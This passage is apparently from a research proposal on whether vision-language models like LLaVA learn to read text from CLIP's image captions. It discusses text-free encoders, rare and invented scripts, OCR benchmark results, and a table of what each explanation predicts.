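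With only 12 million pairs, perhaps none of the versions would read, and the comparison would show nothing. Lin and colleagues released a text-free CLIP trained on about nine times as many pairs, and testing it in LLaVA would require only the training stages that take little compute. A poor result could simply mean that it is a weaker encoder than OpenAI's CLIP, so the test needs a suitable comparison.

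One candidate is an encoder trained on 128 million unfiltered image-text pairs from DataComp, another public collection. Lin and colleagues found that it recognised only 17.6% of ImageNet pictures, against 52.6% for the text-free model, but its average similarity between rendered words and their typed forms was higher, at 0.268 against 0.163. If LLaVA read better with this encoder than with the text-free one, general visual skill could not explain the improvement.

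No filter removes all the text. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their text-free set still contains some captions that repeat words in the picture, because the program that searched for text makes mistakes. Even if a check of 1,000 of the remaining pictures found no text, the upper end of the Wilson interval for the share with text would be 0.38%, or about 410,000 of the 107 million pictures. LLaVAR substantially improved on LLaVA's reading by training on about that many text pictures, although those came with full transcripts.

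If the ability disappears, the leftover text evidently wasn't enough to produce it. A surviving ability is harder to interpret, because the leftover text may be the reason for it. To check, the group can add images containing text back in known amounts, such as 0.1%, 1% and 10% of the training set. If reading ability hardly changes across these amounts, the leftover text is unlikely to explain it.

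### Rare and invented scripts

Rare scripts offer an easier way to limit what a model has seen. Nearly every script has its own codes in Unicode, the standard that assigns a code to each character. Searching LAION's captions for those codes would therefore show roughly how many captions could have repeated text in that script.

*GlotOCR Bench* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 systems on clean images of text in 158 scripts. It counted a sentence as correct if no more than 5% of its characters were wrong. The best system got 95.3% of sentences right in the Latin alphabet and 82.7% in nine other widely used scripts. Across the remaining 148 scripts, no system averaged more than 7.7%. The three best systems got no sentences right in Deseret or Shavian, two alphabets invented in the 19th and 20th centuries for writing English.

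Kargaran and colleagues attribute this pattern to how much of each script the models saw in training. But they did not have the training data and instead sorted scripts by their prevalence on the web. Rare scripts could also be harder to read for other reasons. Comparing systems on the same script gives better evidence, since the shapes are identical. In Georgian and Armenian, dots.ocr got 97% and 93% of sentences right, while PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 got none right in either script. The shapes are evidently readable, so the gap must come from the systems' training or design.

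The score of zero on Deseret is weaker evidence about untrained reading than it seems, because nobody can transcribe an unfamiliar alphabet without learning which character each shape stands for, however clearly they see it. Kargaran and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the script's name and a typed list of the characters in each image, but accuracy did not change on 125 of 149 scripts. A typed list doesn't help a model that has never connected those characters with their shapes.

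A fairer test would show in the picture what each symbol stands for. The group draws six new shapes, which no training data can contain. Each image has a key that matches each shape to a Latin letter, and a string of four shapes to decode. A comparison task replaces the new shapes with familiar letters, so R might stand for M. Both tasks require the same lookup, so a difference in results comes from the unfamiliar shapes. The original LLaVA may fail both tasks because it can't follow the key, in which case the test doesn't measure its vision.

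OCR models can normally output only the characters they were trained on, as *Classifying the Unknown* (2025) notes. It presents a method for recognising new symbols from examples supplied with the task. *Reasoning Over the Glyphs* (2025) uses puzzles in writing systems that have no Unicode characters, so web captions could not have contained their text. These puzzles also test reasoning about language, which makes a failure harder to interpret.

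Fine-tuning is another option. *Finetuning Vision-Language Models as OCR Systems for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) describes training three open models to read Manchu. Counting how many examples a model needs to learn a script would show how well its encoder already separates the shapes, but the model would then have been trained to read that script.

### What each account predicts

The table shows what each account predicts. "Floor" means the score from the wrong-image control. The last column lists the accounts that the test cannot separate because they predict the same result.

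| Test | Joining two general models | Captions taught CLIP | Guessing, leaks or lenient scoring | Cannot decide between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common words in clear type | high | high | high | all three |
| Random letters in clear type | above floor | above floor | floor | joining and captions |
| Near misses | mostly as printed | mostly as printed | mostly the familiar word | joining and captions |
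| Photographs with the text covered | floor | floor | above floor | joining and captions |
| New photographs instead of old test images | no change | no change | lower if answers leaked | joining and captions |
| "Unisex" words against "whereas" words | little difference | "unisex" words better | "whereas" words better | – |
| LLaVA's own data without text | no change | little change | little change | all three |
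| Encoder trained without text, common words | little change | large fall | little change | joining and guessing |
| Encoder trained without text, random letters | stays above floor | falls to floor | floor before and after | – |
| Repeated words deleted from captions, random letters | stays above floor | falls to floor | floor before and after | – |
| Invented alphabet without a key | fails | fails | fails | all three |
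| Invented alphabet with a key, against Latin letters | about equal | Latin letters better | both at chance | – |

Retraining the encoder is the strongest test, but only if researchers score the model on strings it can't guess. With common words, a score that stays high after retraining could mean either that captions were unnecessary or that the model was guessing from a few visible strokes.

The predictions for random letters depend on the encoder passing on letter shapes as well as word meanings. If LLaVA scores near the floor on random letters before retraining, the group would have to compare the retrained models on rare words and near misses instead, although guessing is harder to rule out with those.
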